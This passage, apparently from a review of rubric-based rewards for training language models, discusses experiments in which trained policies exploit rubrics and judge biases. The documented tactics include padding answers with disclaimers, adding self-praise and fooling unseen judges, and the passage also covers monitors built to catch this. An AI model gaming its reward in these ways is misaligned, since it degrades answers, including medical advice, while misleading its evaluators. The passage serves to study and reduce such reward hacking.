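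During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as a line about seeing a doctor, which are easier to add than medicine is to learn. The share met there rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, although these criteria carried only 8.4% of the weight. Criteria for specific factual statements carried about half the weight, but the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

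The researchers stress that this evidence is correlational. When they compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more inclusion criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of inclusion criteria met, so the extra errors may come mostly from making more claims rather than from a higher error rate per claim. The smaller declines on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, also fit the explanation, but its prompts differ too. Establishing the cause would require rebalancing the weights and training again.

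The judges without the rubric also had criteria to follow. They had to rate the first five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it amounts to a short rubric against padding. A judge asked only which answer was better might have judged the trained policy more favorably. The paper also doesn't report several training runs for any of its setups, so it can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

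The harm from gaps in a rubric also depends on the quality of the judge. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality in medicine by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for the strong judge. In science the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge more than halved the decline in both subjects, even though the rubrics had the same gaps.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

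*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in training a medical model but attributes it to the weighted sum instead of missing criteria. The reward favoured padding even before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Recommending a needless high-risk test barely changed it (+0.3), and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

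The policy's appropriateness score, which the paper measures with physician-written criteria withheld from training, fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Answer length alone doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but the final score was 27.1, about the same as the 26.0 with the original limit.

In the paper's earlier results, replacing the sum with one overall score for the same checklist helped considerably. The effect was larger for an 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 47.6 with the overall score and 29.5 with the sum. Missing criteria can't explain that difference, because the criteria were identical.

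Another of the paper's experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues, though. The researchers added one general criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised the test score of the policy trained on the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, and that of the policy trained on an overall score from 36.7 to 44.1. Such an improvement would be expected if the original checklists were incomplete. Both explanations are probably partly right, as neither adding the criterion nor using an overall score, nor doing both, restored the untrained model's 54.1. The added criterion closely resembles what the test measures, so it may have improved general quality less than it improved the test scores.

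The reversal doesn't always occur. On a different set of appropriateness criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered scores in three of four subjects (by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue) but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric also disagreed about science. When they had a clear preference, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers about 90% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them about 1% of the time. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek's verdicts seemed to give more weight to the added completeness. An overall verdict can therefore reveal a possible gap in a rubric without settling whether the answers got worse.

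### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang and colleagues got round this by building the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric and a second looks only for a planted feature. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. This is a large bonus, since the researchers counted any answer with a rubric score above 0.5 as successful. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can watch both parts.

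They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases, which favoured certain words, a warm tone, self-praise or a three-part format. Each bias had one run on health questions from HealthBench and one on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced those features there.

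The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring outputs. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means successful answers were more likely than unsuccessful ones to show the feature.

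| Training data | Planted bias | Exploitation starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Policies generally found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already occurred in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work around it, until the policy produces it often enough to collect the bonus regularly. If so, the most urgent biases to fix in a judge may be those that favor features that look like signs of quality. However, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* found that how common a feature is before training is important, and six runs are too few to separate the two explanations.

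Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm. After training on health questions, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without a planted bias. A test that stopped at step 400 would have missed the problem.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could detect exploitation from ordinary training logs, without seeing the two parts of the reward. The agent compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and writes code to count it. With its best underlying model, it dated the start of exploitation in all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed three of the six cases, even when it could see the scores.

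All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also searched logs of completed runs for features that are easy to count. An agent might have much more trouble noticing that a judge had begun to accept partly met criteria.

CHERRL shows that a rubric doesn't protect a reward from a bias in the judge. It can't show whether rubrics make such biases rarer or weaker, because the bias it plants is a bonus that stays the same size whatever the criteria are.

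### Scoring on a random subset of criteria

A rubric normally rewards the same features at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make it a moving target by leaving out a random share of the criteria each time. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays in and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The method scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same subset of criteria, since otherwise an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier. The subset always has at least three criteria. The judge still checks the full list in one request, so the method requires no extra judging.

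On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, every answer's average lead over its group shrinks by a factor of $1-f$, and GRPO's scaling cancels that. But dropout makes the reward less reliable for an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points before dropout, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. With $f$ at 0.5, the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues offer this difference in reliability as an intuition about why dropout might work, not as a proven mechanism.

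They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a reference judge, grading the policy on test questions from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA. The reference score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% at about step 240, then declined while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

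| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are more convincing. Dropout scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. The 8-billion-parameter policy also received less false credit. At the 50% dropout rate, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

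The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The largest was from 23.2 without dropout to 26.2 with it, but Yang and colleagues ran that dropout setting twice, and the second run scored 23.1. Nearly all the other results come from single runs.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy lost 16.4 points after its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were about the same in medicine and only slightly higher with dropout in science, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. The decline may have continued partly because dropout can't remove an error that affects most criteria. For example, if a judge is more lenient with long answers on every criterion, every subset of criteria rewards length.

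Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each drops out half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. A version that groups similar criteria and drops them together did better than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the medical setting that was run twice, and averaging both runs of each version reduces it to about 0.9.

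A dropout rate of 60% was too high, lowering the large medical policy's score to 27.7, from 28.2 without dropout. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, scored 27.0. Yang and colleagues suspect that this method concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### Finding faults and creating targets

The main advantage of separate criteria in these experiments was that the researchers could see what had gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could count false credits, sort them by cause and show that disclaimers had improved far more than factual statements. Developers can also repair written criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in rubrics before training starts, and a developer could combine this with dropout during training.

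However, the log doesn't show which credits are false, so the developer still needs a better judge to check it.

Scoring criteria separately has a drawback: it gives the policy many narrow ways to earn reward, some much easier than others, whereas an overall judge can at least lower an answer's score for padding. Having the judge read the criteria and then give one overall score doesn't reliably prevent exploitation, since Liu and colleagues found that policies still exploited non-reasoning judges that had rubrics.

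### Keeping an overall score beside the criteria

A hybrid reward could use both kinds of score:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{rubric}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{overall}}$$

An answer that meets all three warfarin criteria but recommends ten times the normal dose of ibuprofen scores 1.0 on the rubric, though a competent overall judge might give it 0.2. A safe answer in slightly technical language scores 0.85 on the rubric and perhaps 0.8 from the judge. The dangerous answer scores higher on the rubric alone, but if the two scores are weighted equally, the safe answer scores 0.825 and the dangerous one 0.60.

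However, the safe answer wins only if $\lambda$, the weight of the overall score, is above 0.2. The schedule in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* would put the dangerous answer ahead once that weight had fallen far enough. Multiplying the two scores would be stricter, because a high rubric score could no longer make up for a very low overall one. The dangerous answer would get 0.20 and the safe answer 0.68.

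A hybrid helps most when the two scores have different weaknesses. If the same model gives both scores, self-praise or an authoritative tone might raise them together. Of these experiments, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing a hybrid. Its general criterion raised appropriateness by about 6 to 8 points under all three ways of combining criteria that the researchers tried, but the criterion's verdicts were poor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the cases in which the training judge had failed the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and classified 52% of those failures as unwarranted. The criterion mostly detected extra length, and its verdicts hardly changed when the researchers deleted an answer's key sentence.

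Other hybrids use programs for as much of the grading as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also shows the language model only the evidence needed for each criterion, so less material can sway its verdict. It handles serious faults, such as endless repetition, separately. These measures should reduce false credits, but a program can't check for a requirement that nobody wrote down.

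The developer could also leave the overall score out of the reward and use it only to detect exploitation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, comparing a few hundred answers without the rubric would have revealed the problem, which did not show up in either the training reward or the stopping signal. Because the policy never trains on these verdicts, it is not directly rewarded for exploiting them. The verdicts could still be misleading, since the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled judges they had never trained against.

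### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether a policy exploits separate criteria more or less than a plain overall score. Mahmoud and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues used rubrics in every run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to making this comparison, but its overall judge always received the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on a plain overall score as well as on rubrics, but they compared benchmark results and didn't track exploitation during training.

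A direct test would train four copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same judge and number of steps. One would train on an overall score given without criteria, another on a weighted sum, a third on an overall score from a judge that had read the criteria, and the fourth on a hybrid. Researchers would need to repeat each run, because Yang and colleagues' two medical runs differed by about as much as the effect they were measuring. The researchers would also need to report the cost of judging.

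The hardest part is choosing a fair final test. HealthBench could favour a policy trained on criteria, while a judge that gives overall scores could favour a policy trained on overall scores. It would be better to have doctors compare the answers without knowing which reward had produced them, especially if they had time to check the claims. Maths problems with withheld answers would provide ground truth, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. They would be good for measuring false credits but less useful for studying gaps in a rubric, because a maths answer that meets every important criterion is rarely bad.
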